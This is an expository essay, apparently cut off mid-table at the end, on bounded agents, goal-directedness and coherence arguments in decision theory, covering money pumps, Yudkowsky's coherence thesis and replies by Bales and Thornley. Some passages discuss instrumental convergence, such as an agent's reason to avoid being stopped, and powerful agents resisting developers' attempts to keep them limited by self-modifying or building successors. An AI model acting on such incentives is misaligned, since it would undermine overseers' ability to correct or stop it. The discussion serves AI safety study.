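# Why bounded agents can look as if they have no goals, and whether they are still dangerous

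## Goals, beliefs and the three limits of a bounded agent

A bounded agent is one with limited computation, time, memory or information. All people, animals and machines that choose what to do are bounded agents. The idea goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly informed, perfectly calculating "economic man" with a standard of rational behaviour that real organisms could meet, given the information and computing power they have.

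It is hard to infer a bounded agent's goals from its behavior. An agent that lacks facts, believes falsehoods or cannot think far enough ahead may double back, stand still or head for a locked door, and an observer may conclude that it wants nothing in particular. This matters in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, because much of the concern about advanced AI involves systems that pursue goals competently. A system that blunders may have no goal, or it may have one that its limits keep it from pursuing well. In the second case, its blunders are a poor guide to what it would do without those limits.

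### Utility, probability and coherence

Decision theory describes an agent with two sets of numbers. Utility measures how strongly the agent prefers each outcome to the alternatives. Subjective probability measures how confident the agent is that something is true. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the agent gives it:

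EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

An expected utility maximiser picks the act with the highest expected utility. Its preferences need not be selfish, and its probabilities reflect its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

Utility has to record how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as how it ranks them. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Staying dry with an umbrella in hand has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. In 1944 John von Neumann and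 Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to measure strength of preference. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. If she finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale.

Coherence is consistency among an agent's preferences and probabilities, such that some utility function and some set of probabilities fit them all. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated it as four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

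- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** for any middling option, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same chance in each, does not reverse the preference between them.

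An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. A decade later the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to choices in which the agent isn't given the probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function for its beliefs as well as a utility function for its desires.

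These conditions do not require the beliefs to be true. For example, a person who is certain that the moon is hollow can be fully coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside whether an agent's desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable.

An incoherent agent, however, can be exploitable, meaning it will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off by its own standards. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person will pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to get the apple back. People disagree about whether such losses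 push real agents towards coherence.

### Goal-directed behaviour

Being coherent is different from having a goal. AI Impacts, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others. Something that lies on the floor and twitches might be maximising a utility function for those twitches, but few people would call it goal-directed.

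Goal-directed behaviour is sensitive to its consequences. An agent, or the process that made it, selects the behaviour because it tends to bring about some outcome, and the behaviour would change if another way of bringing about that outcome worked better. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its formal definition of agency on the second condition. It gives the contrasting example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it does not count as an agent. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

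In the worked example, a mouse on ice starts in the middle of three squares and steps left or right, but slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time and stepping left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, a goal-directed mouse starts stepping left.

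The condition that the mouse learns of the change matters for bounded agents, because a mouse that keeps stepping right without knowing about the move has not failed the test. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat by itself as an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. They reach the same verdict on most systems that learn by trial and reward, because the training process adapts but the trained policy, once frozen, generally does not.

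### Two cafés and three walkers

Three kinds of limits can make an agent look foolish, and a small example can separate them. A walker gains 10 units of utility from a cup of coffee and loses 1 for each minute of walking. The near café is 3 minutes away and may be closed. The far café is 6 minutes away and certainly open. The example assumes that a walker who finds the near café closed gives up, and that the walk home doesn't reduce utility. If the walker thinks the near café is open with probability p, going there has an expected utility of 10p − 3. Going to the far café has a utility of 4 and staying at home has a utility of 0, so the near café is the best choice whenever p is above 0.7.

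The misinformed walker is 90% sure that the near café is open. It expects 6 from the near café and 4 from the far one, so it sets out for the near one and finds it closed. It loses 3 when it could have gained 4 at the far one. This is an example of inaccurate belief, which means high confidence in something false or low confidence in something true.

The unsure walker thinks there is a 50% chance that the near café is open. It expects a value of 2 there and 4 at the far café, so it goes to the far one, even on days when the near one is open and would have been worth 7. This will seem odd to a neighbour who can see the lights on in the near café. The walker has limited knowledge, which means it is uncertain about facts that matter to the choice. If the near café does open every other day, the walker's policy is the best one possible with the same information, since the far café yields 4 every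 day and the near one would yield 2 on average.

The short-sighted walker knows that the near café is closed and the far one is open, but it plans only 5 minutes ahead. No walk that short gets it coffee, so every walk looks like wasted effort and it stays at home. If something forces it outside, all directions look equally bad and it wanders. This is imperfect reasoning, because the walker fails to work out what its own goals and beliefs imply.

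The misinformed walker and the unsure walker are both coherent expected utility maximisers given their probabilities, and they look foolish only to an observer who knows more. The short-sighted walker departs from expected utility theory because it stays at home even though, by its own utilities and beliefs, the far café is worth 4 and staying at home is worth 0.

The remedies differ too. The misinformed walker turns towards the far café as soon as it learns that the near one has closed, and the unsure walker goes to the near café once it learns that the café is open today. Telling the short-sighted walker about the far café changes nothing, because it already has the facts. But if the far café is moved one minute closer, this walker sets off immediately, for a gain of 5.

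Decision theory's probability axioms require an agent to know everything that follows logically from what it knows. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, Savage considers a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. On a big enough problem, every real agent can look only part of the way ahead. Simon reckoned that an exhaustive analysis of chess, for example, would involve more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

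The verdict on that walker depends on the stipulation that coffee is worth 10. An observer who saw only that the walker stayed at home could suppose that coffee is worth 5 to it, in which case the trip to the far café is worth −1 and staying in is the right choice.

The division into imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs comes from the essay *Goal-directedness*, part of a project to clarify that concept. The essay starts with a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and drowns. "The wasp wants to be in the trap" predicts this behaviour better than "the wasp wants sugar", although hardly anyone believes that the wasp wants to be there. The essay proposes that an explanation include the agent's limits as well as its goal. A wasp that wants food for the nest and overestimates its chance of getting out again will fly into the trap, so its behaviour can be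 explained without assuming that it wants to drown.

The essay's other examples show that these limits are common. A weak chess program loses more games than it wins because it searches too few moves ahead and judges positions by crude signs such as the number of pieces left. Judged only by its results, it looks as if it is trying to lose. In liar's dice, players hide their own dice and make claims about all the dice on the table, so a player cannot know what dice the others have, however well they reason. An animal that cannot tell sweet berries from poisonous ones will sensibly avoid both, though an observer who can tell them apart sees it refusing the best food around. If a sweet berry is worth 2, a poisonous one is worth −100, and one plant in fifty is poisonous, the average berry is worth −0.04.

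*Goal-directedness* also concedes that the three limits overlap. The café example separates them more neatly than real cases do. Suppose the misinformed walker read a closing-down notice for the near café yesterday but never concluded that it would be closed. Its belief is then inaccurate because of imperfect reasoning. The walker is also incoherent, since its confidence in the near café doesn't fit the rest of what it knows. A misinformed agent can therefore be a faultless maximiser only if its error came from missing or misleading evidence.

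### Noisy choice and satisficing

Researchers who want to describe imperfect agents without modelling each limit in detail often use one of two simpler models. In noisy choice, or Boltzmann rationality, the agent picks better options more often but not always:

P(option) = exp(U(option) / T) / sum over all options of exp(U / T)

T is the temperature. Under this rule, the misinformed walker, who expects 6 from the near café and 4 from the far one, goes to the near café 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% of the time at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the walker becomes a strict maximiser, and as it rises without limit, the walker's choices become random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the same rule with a parameter alpha, which is one divided by the temperature. Its model represents false beliefs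 separately from alpha. In one example, a walker on a street grid takes a path that might lead to a noodle shop that is closed. If the walker firmly believes the shop is open, the path suggests that it likes noodles. If it does not believe this, the path is no evidence either way.

Noisy choice also gives a way to measure how goal-directed a system is without requiring it to be good at reaching its goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better an observer can predict it by assuming that it optimises a certain utility function, with the best-fitting level of noise, than by guessing at random. If a mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting noise level (the temperature) is about 1.44 and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that never errs scores 0.69 and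 one that moves at random scores 0, so mistakes lower the score but need not bring it to zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, which MacDermott and colleagues accept because they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

The method works much less well for short-sightedness. The short-sighted walker has three options, worth 4 (the far café), 0 (home) and −3 (the near café, which it knows to be closed). A noisy walker at temperature 1 would go to the far café 98% of the time and stay at home about one day in 56. The short-sighted walker stays at home every day. Its score for the goal of getting coffee without too much walking is below 0.01, on a scale that runs to 1.10. By this measure it has almost no goal, though by assumption it wants coffee as much as the other two walkers do.

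*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains why the usual noisy-choice model can't represent a failure to look ahead. That model first works out the value of every state of the world, all the way to the goal, and only then adds randomness to the action. It can therefore represent an agent that carries out the wrong action, but not one that plans too few steps. The paper's own model distinguishes three kinds of mistake: confusing the goal with a similar one (spelling "paer" for "pear"), planning too few steps (leaving the house without your keys), and carrying out the wrong action. In one of the paper's puzzles, an agent has to collect a gem from behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that plans a few steps at a time uses its only key on the first door, reaches the second, and is permanently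 stuck.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on what the modeller has already assumed about goals and agents. The short-sighted walker partly supports this claim, since its staying at home fits a love of coffee only if the modeller includes its 5-minute horizon. But the horizon is a fact about the walker that an experimenter could discover by moving the café closer and watching what happens. Some models are therefore better than others, even though the score depends on the model.

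Satisficing, the other simple model, is Simon's. The agent sets a threshold, or aspiration level, and considers its options until it finds one that reaches it:

choose any option with U(option) ≥ threshold

With a threshold of 3, the misinformed walker will accept whichever café it thinks of first, since it expects 6 from the near one and 4 from the other. With a threshold of 5, it will accept only the near café. With a threshold of 7, neither qualifies, and it has to lower its threshold or stay at home. Simon at first regarded satisficing as the resort of people who "have not the wits to maximize". Engineers now also use it by design, for instance when they tune a classifier for the highest accuracy but require only that its running time and false alarm rate stay within set limits. A satisficer can pass up a better option without any randomness, and an observer who does not know its threshold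 may think it is indifferent.

### Why maximisers cause concern

The worry about maximisers rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that many agents will pursue the same means because those means serve a wide range of final goals. Kenton and colleagues, citing work by Steve Omohundro from 2008, give resource acquisition and self-preservation as examples, and offer them as one reason why AI systems that pursue their goals competently might be dangerous. An agent doesn't need a survival instinct for this reasoning to apply. A walker that expects a gain of 4 from the far café loses that gain if somebody stops it at the door, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped. It would have the same reason if it were going out for tea or a newspaper, and carrying money would help with all three errands. A maximiser also never reaches a point where success is likely enough, because any step that makes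 success slightly more likely is worth taking unless it loses more than it gains. There is a separate dispute about whether the argument needs a strict maximiser and what theorists have proved about it.

Bounded agents raise the questions of whether their limits explain why an agent with a goal can look as though it had none, and whether the same limits remove the danger. The limits do explain this for the three walkers, but only because the example stipulates what coffee is worth and what each walker believes. An observer of a real animal or AI system has to infer both from behaviour. As for the danger, the misinformed walker heads for the wrong door with as much determination as it would for the right one. The short-sighted walker ignores anything more than five minutes away, but it still picks the best option it can find within those five minutes.

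## The view that optimisation removes visible mistakes

The short-sighted walker forgoes 4 units of utility each day it stays at home. Anyone who reviewed its week would notice the loss, and anyone able to change how it plans would have a reason to let it look one minute further ahead. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky generalised this idea in 2015 in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many about AI alignment. He argues that incoherent behaviour causes losses for an agent, and that whatever makes an agent powerful also tends to find and remove such losses. If so, people should not be able to predict any specific incoherence in a powerful agent.

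### Taxi rides and a two-penny switch

The argument starts from the kind of loss that circular preferences among apples, pears and quinces bring about. Suppose a traveller in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi there. Once in San Francisco, the traveller would rather be in San Jose and pays another $50. In San Jose, the traveller finds Berkeley more attractive and pays $50 to go back. Three rides have cost $150 and changed nothing else. A utility function that fitted these preferences would need

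U(San Francisco) > U(Berkeley)
U(San Jose) > U(San Francisco)
U(Berkeley) > U(San Jose)

and together these inequalities make Berkeley better than itself.

The traveller's preferences among cities are circular, so they provide no consistent standard for judging the trip. Calling it a waste depends on the traveller's preference for money, which Yudkowsky assumes to be coherent. By that standard, staying in Berkeley dominates the round trip, meaning that it is better in one respect the traveller cares about and worse in none. Economists can elicit circular preferences from people in the laboratory, especially if they mix the choices that form the circle with other questions.

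His second example is a simplified version of the Allais paradox. Gamble 1A pays $1 million for certain, while gamble 1B gives a 90% chance of $5 million and otherwise pays nothing. Most people choose 1A. A separate group chooses between gamble 2A, which gives a 10% chance of $1 million, and gamble 2B, which gives a 9% chance of $5 million. Most of this group choose 2B.

Each choice makes sense by itself. If getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 95 and $5 million has utility 100, then 1A is worth 95 and 1B is worth 90. But with the same utilities 2A is worth 9.5 and 2B only 9, so a person who chose 1A for this reason should also choose 2A. No other utilities would help. The two popular choices require

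1A over 1B: U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)
2B over 2A: 0.09 × U($5 million) > 0.1 × U($1 million)

Multiplying the second line by ten gives 0.9 × U($5 million) > U($1 million), which contradicts the first. These preferences violate the independence axiom. Gamble 2A is a one-in-ten chance of playing 1A, and gamble 2B is a one-in-ten chance of playing 1B, with nothing in the other nine cases. Adding the same nine empty cases to both options should not reverse the preference between them.

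Some people took the paradox to show that something was wrong with the axioms. Yudkowsky replies by showing how the pair of choices can lose the player money. Two ten-sided dice will give a number from 00 to 99. A switch, now set to A, determines whether the player gets gamble 2A, which pays $1 million on 90 to 99, or 2B, which pays $5 million on 91 to 99. The player prefers 2B and pays a penny to move the switch to B. Then the first die, which gives the tens digit, comes up 9. The player must now choose between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, which is the choice between 1A and 1B, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

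The switch is back where it started, and the player is two cents poorer. If the first die had shown any other digit, both gambles would have paid nothing, and the player would have spent the first penny for nothing. So the player would have done better to leave the switch alone, however the dice fell.

### Why optimisation would remove the waste

An agent that knows no decision theory can still stop taking circular taxi rides once it notices that it has spent $150 and is still in Berkeley. The correction can also come from outside. Programmers do not want their AI to waste money this way, a system that learns from reward gets more reward when it stops, and natural selection favours animals that waste less. Yudkowsky expects all these processes to remove particular losses one at a time, provided the remedy doesn't take too much computation.

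AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also emphasises that coherence arguments change nothing by themselves. They describe incentives, which may act on the agent or on the process that produces it. *Agency and Coherence* describes how such pressure might build up in a population of simple replicators. At first, only chance events harm the incoherent ones. Once some coherent agents exist, they have a reason to seek out incoherent ones and exploit them, so incoherence becomes a greater disadvantage.

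The argument also depends on powerful agents having gone through this kind of process. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to expect this, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building a powerful agent tend to involve strong and general optimisation, and an agent that became powerful without it would probably optimise itself. To avoid both, developers would have to put a great deal of computing power into known algorithms and then stop the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents, which the article describes as the harder part.

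People who read the original pages reported that Yudkowsky gave a probability of 85% to the thesis and 75% to the premise that a powerful agent will have undergone strong, general optimisation. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 64% that a powerful agent would be highly optimised and would appear coherent for that reason. One of these readers was unsure whether the 85% meant that the whole argument might be mistaken, or that it was right about most agents and wrong about some.

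### What a bounded agent can afford

The word "appear" in the thesis matters, because Yudkowsky concedes that no bounded agent can afford perfect coherence. His example concerns a theorem A and a lemma B that is very helpful in proving it. Probability theory requires that

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A is true in every case in which A and B are both true. Suppose somebody asks an agent how likely A is, and it answers 40%. Somebody then asks how likely it is that A and B are both true. The question draws the agent's attention to the lemma, it sees how a proof might go, and it answers 60%. The agent may never have held both opinions at once, since on seeing the lemma it would also have raised its estimate for A. But an observer with a record of the answers can point out that the second number should not exceed the first, and that the agent received no new evidence about the world in between.

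The agent could avoid every such mistake only if it knew in advance which lemmas help prove which theorems. Savage noticed the same impossible demand in the bet on a digit of π. Yudkowsky therefore settles for two weaker theses.

One thesis is that some bounded version of rationality exists, including a theory of uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and that advanced agents will appear to people to obey it strictly. He finds this plausible, but it leaves a large gap because the bounded version is unspecified. Theorists have since proposed formal candidates. The other thesis is that people will not be able to predict any specific, large incoherence, and he thinks any practical conclusion should rest on this one. If an incoherence is simple enough for a person to predict, a more powerful agent has the resources to find it too, and if it is large enough for people to care about, it does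 enough damage to be worth removing.

In the café example, this thesis rules out a heavily optimised version of the short-sighted walker, because that walker's mistake is easy to predict and fix. It does not rule out the misinformed walker, whose mistake comes from bad evidence. A heavily optimised walker may also still make planning mistakes, such as missing a route that no human observer has thought of either.

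Yudkowsky acknowledges a gap in the second half of the argument. Some predictable incoherence might do no damage, so removing it would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. An agent could keep such habits indefinitely, though nobody could use them to make it worse off. He also allows that a particular kind of optimisation might produce a powerful agent but leave one kind of incoherence in place. The agent would keep that flaw only if it also overlooked or tolerated it when improving itself. Finally, he admits that the argument has an unstated last step, from "we cannot predict any specific violation" to "we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent", but he knows of no relevant case where this step fails.

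Yudkowsky allows that there are so many possible designs for minds that some powerful ones very probably do not look coherent. There may also be a better theory of decision than expected utility that humans have not discovered, and an agent that followed it might look incoherent by present standards. He therefore warns AI developers against relying on coherence, and says that a safety plan needs another safeguard if it would fail catastrophically should the AI not follow expected utility theory.

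### Ways of building an agent that stays incoherent

Whether the thesis holds also depends on what developers optimise for. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) refers to three ways the thesis could be false, listed by Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety. Dai gave a reason to doubt each of them.

No process can train or test an agent in every situation it might meet, so an agent may behave coherently in familiar situations and incoherently in unfamiliar ones. Bales similarly concludes that if current machine learning makes a system resemble an expected utility maximiser, the resemblance should be closest in situations like those in training. Dai cautions, however, that training across a broad enough range of situations could produce an agent that explicitly calculates expected utilities. It would continue to do so in unfamiliar situations, although its utility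 function there might be very hard to predict. Dai considers humans a good example.

Developers might also optimise an AI to use little computing power, as Eric Drexler has suggested for safety reasons. If computation is expensive, removing some incoherence can take more of it than the improvement is worth. This fits Yudkowsky's condition that the remedy must come at a reasonable price. However, the price of computing power keeps falling, so this approach depends on developers acting as if it were higher than it is. The first developer to stop doing so could gain a large advantage over the others.

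Finally, the makers may want an agent to remain incoherent because they do not know how to make it coherent in a way they would accept. Peter Eckersley proposed that an AI could deal with moral uncertainty by randomly picking one of several subagents, each representing a different moral theory, to make each decision. The resulting choices would not fit a single utility function. But one subagent might use its turn to rewrite the whole system to suit itself, or several might agree to merge. Competition with coherent agents could also make the arrangement too hard to sustain.

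The exception for unfamiliar situations is the hardest to dismiss, since it does not require anyone to choose incoherence or give anything up for it. The exception has a caveat, but this applies only to agents that explicitly calculate expected utilities, and Yudkowsky's argument does not guarantee that optimisation will produce such agents. The argument predicts what agents' behaviour will look like, and many internal mechanisms could produce the same behaviour in the situations that shaped the agents.

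### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

Many people who discuss AI rely on a stronger argument than Yudkowsky's. They argue that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that it will therefore maximise expected utility. Bales rejects this argument but notes that Yudkowsky's own position is more nuanced.

The argument's first premise needs a money pump for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires each pump to make an otherwise rational agent that violates the condition pay for something it could have kept for free, even though the agent knew in advance what choices it would face. The two-penny switch does not meet this standard as it stands. A player who foresaw the second payment would realise that the first was pointless, leave the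 switch alone and keep both pennies.

Bales accepts that philosophers have constructed exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but he finds none for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and will not accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and will pay the same to avoid a risk of 0.01% or less. The agent does not suffer a certain loss, even if the payment seems foolish, because its penny removes a risk that it cares about.

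An AI designed to promote wellbeing could violate continuity if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. Bales doubts that a swindler could easily profit from this violation. A stranger might promise to prevent infinite suffering in return for £100, but the AI would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the money could do more elsewhere. Since no money pump argument supports continuity, he suggests either treating it as a simplifying assumption or using a formal model of choice that does without it.

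His case against the second premise, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, is closer to Yudkowsky's concerns. Companies operate under strong competitive pressure, but many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so its preferences are circular, like the taxi passenger's. Competition has not removed majority voting, presumably because the cycles rarely do harm or because voting has benefits that outweigh them.

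If the cycles are harmless, the board falls under Yudkowsky's own exception for harmless incoherence. If they do damage but voting is still worth keeping, the board is a harder case for him, because a person can predict the incoherence and a well-optimised institution keeps it anyway, since the remedy would be worse than the flaw. Yudkowsky does say that optimisation removes incoherence only when this takes a reasonable amount of computation, but a board that gave up voting would lose something else, such as its members' support.

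Bales expects AI systems to face similar trade-offs. An agent gains nothing by protecting itself against swindles that nobody will attempt, and a swindler must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the means to do so. Even a perfectly coherent agent remains vulnerable to fraud, threats and traders with better information. Teaching the agent about the stock market might be a better use of effort than making it coherent. Exact maximisation is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail, although a coarser description or an approximation may be manageable.

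An incoherent AI might not want its successors to be coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that shares the first two preferences but prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. The builder prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome. This weakens Yudkowsky's expectation that agents will correct themselves. A traveller who regrets spending $150 has a reason to stop going round in circles, but that regret doesn't determine which of the three preferences to give up.

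The replicators in *Agency and Coherence* partly answer the claim that most swindles are hypothetical. In a world full of capable agents looking for an advantage, someone is more likely to find an exploitable preference and act on it. Bales himself leaves open whether AI systems would exploit one another in ways that people can't, for example by reading each other's source code. He concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation is real but limited, and that it should push AI systems to behave approximately like agents that nobody can exploit, mainly in the situations that they are most likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is close to Yudkowsky's second thesis, but it gives less assurance that the pressure will remove every flaw that people can predict.

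Bales's remaining objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. This objection is part of the dispute over what behaviour can reveal.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes a different step of the stronger argument. He finds that none of the theorems often cited by writers on AI safety establishes that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete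 and transitive.

Completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, is therefore crucial. Thornley argues that having to act does not make an agent's preferences complete, because there are two ways to lack a preference between options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. The second person has a preferential gap, which no utility function can represent, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the extra dollar would make the person prefer the egg.

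The standard money pump against such gaps takes two steps. The owner of the egg can swap it for the album, because they prefer neither to the other. They can then trade the album and a dollar for the egg, because they also have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. The owner ends up with the original egg and one dollar less.

But the owner's preferences don't require either swap. Thornley proposes preventing the loss with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. An owner who follows this policy after giving up the egg will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley shows that the policy never makes agents act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, that they know what offers are coming and that they can predict their own later choices. Suppose the policy did force someone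 to reject the album and take something even worse. The policy rules out the album only if it is worse than the egg, so by transitivity the other item would be worse than the egg too. An owner who foresaw this would have kept the egg.

A bounded agent may not remember what it has turned down, as the policy requires, or know what lies ahead, as the proof requires. Thornley allows for the lack of foresight by saying that when an agent loses money because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, the loss does not show a defect in its preferences. This is a fair defence of the preferences, but an agent with a poor memory may still lose money.

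One critic of *There are no coherence theorems* offered a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every move from one state of the world to another. If no circular series of moves can make the agent pay more than it receives, its preferences cannot run in a circle. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles, a much weaker result than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic had already acknowledged that the theorem assumes complete preferences, because the agent has a price for every move. Another commenter considered completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Others suggested a system that copies human values, including their gaps, and one trained to do nothing when it detects an unfamiliar situation.

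A further objection is that an agent with gaps may pass up gains even if it avoids losses. A character in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* calls this the obvious reason for optimised systems to avoid preferences that depend on the path taken. Suppose the owner now has the egg minus a dollar, and can recover the dollar only by swapping for the album and then swapping the album for the original egg. An owner who trades only for something preferable will refuse the first swap and never get the dollar back. The other character doubts that competition pushes as hard against missed gains as it does against sure losses. An owner who plans both swaps together would recover the dollar, so an agent with gaps can avoid missing the gain, but it has to plan ahead.

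Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works for his own purpose of predicting how an AI will behave, but he takes Thornley to be asking whether the AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. An agent that follows Thornley's policy with enough foresight could avoid every visible loss and still have gaps in its preferences. Such an agent would be a counterexample to the stronger argument, but not to Yudkowsky's second thesis, because nobody could predict that it would waste money.

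### What the blunders of an early system would mean

If optimisation removes visible mistakes, the blunders of an early AI system provide little reassurance about its successors. The taxi passenger looks harmless because it spends its money on circular trips. Yudkowsky expects further training, its programmers or its own regrets to end these trips and make it a maximiser, which can then spend the money on whatever it still wants. A developer could try to keep the agent incoherent as a safety measure. Yudkowsky thinks this might be possible but difficult, because the developer would have to resist both the process that improves the agent and the agent's own attempts to improve itself and build other agents.

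The argument does not establish that the finished agent would be dangerous. One of Thornley's critics, who believes that AI poses a serious risk, holds that coherence arguments cannot show this on their own and that we need a separate reason to expect the AI to have goals. Thornley agreed. We also cannot tell from the early mistakes what the goals would be. The taxi passenger prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If it drops the first preference, its favourite city becomes Berkeley. If it drops the second, the favourite is San Francisco, and if it drops the third, San Jose. All three resulting agents are coherent, and the record of taxi rides fits each one's history equally well.

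## The view that limited agents are right to be somewhat incoherent

Yudkowsky concedes that no bounded agent has the resources to be perfectly coherent, but he treats the remaining incoherence as waste that optimisation has not yet reached or cannot easily remove. Herbert Simon included the effort of thinking in the decision problem itself, arguing in 1955 that a rational way of making decisions has to suit both the environment and the limited mind that uses it. A person with little time may therefore be right to satisfice, or accept an option that is good enough, even if a longer search would have found a better one. On this view, the best way for a limited agent to pursue its goals may include some incoherence.

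### The best program for a limited machine

Simon described how limited agents decide, but he gave no general method for working out how they should. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by deliberating. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian point out that working out the ideal amount of thinking for each decision also takes thought, and is often harder than making the original decision.

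They avoid the difficulty by judging the agent's program and not its individual acts. A bounded-optimal agent runs

the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the average utility that the program achieves across a set of environments E, with each environment weighted by its probability. Chess shows the difference. A program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. No program on an ordinary computer can play perfectly under tournament rules. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters. That program will still make bad moves. It is the best because no other program that fits on the machine would score higher overall. Russell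 and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which program it is.

They do find the best programs for simpler machines. In one of their examples, a machine has to act before a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. One decision rule has a quality of 0.7 but takes seven seconds, so it finishes in time only 30% of the time and scores 0.21 on average. Another has a quality of only 0.5 but takes five seconds, and it scores 0.25 on average. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the score by c, the best program is the single rule with the highest value of q − ct, where q is the rule's quality and t is its running time in seconds.

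### When contradicting oneself is the best policy

The same calculation can make it worthwhile for an agent to contradict itself. Suppose a walker in an unfamiliar town can choose between two equally distant cafés. A cup of coffee is worth 2 at the better café and 0 at the worse one. The walker has seen both menus and both kitchens, which is enough information to work out which café is better, but doing so takes thought. Each minute of thought subtracts 0.3 from the total value.

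| Minutes of thought | Chance of picking the better café | Net value for one cup | Net value for five cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.20 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 85% | 1.10 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.90 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.64 | 8.0 |

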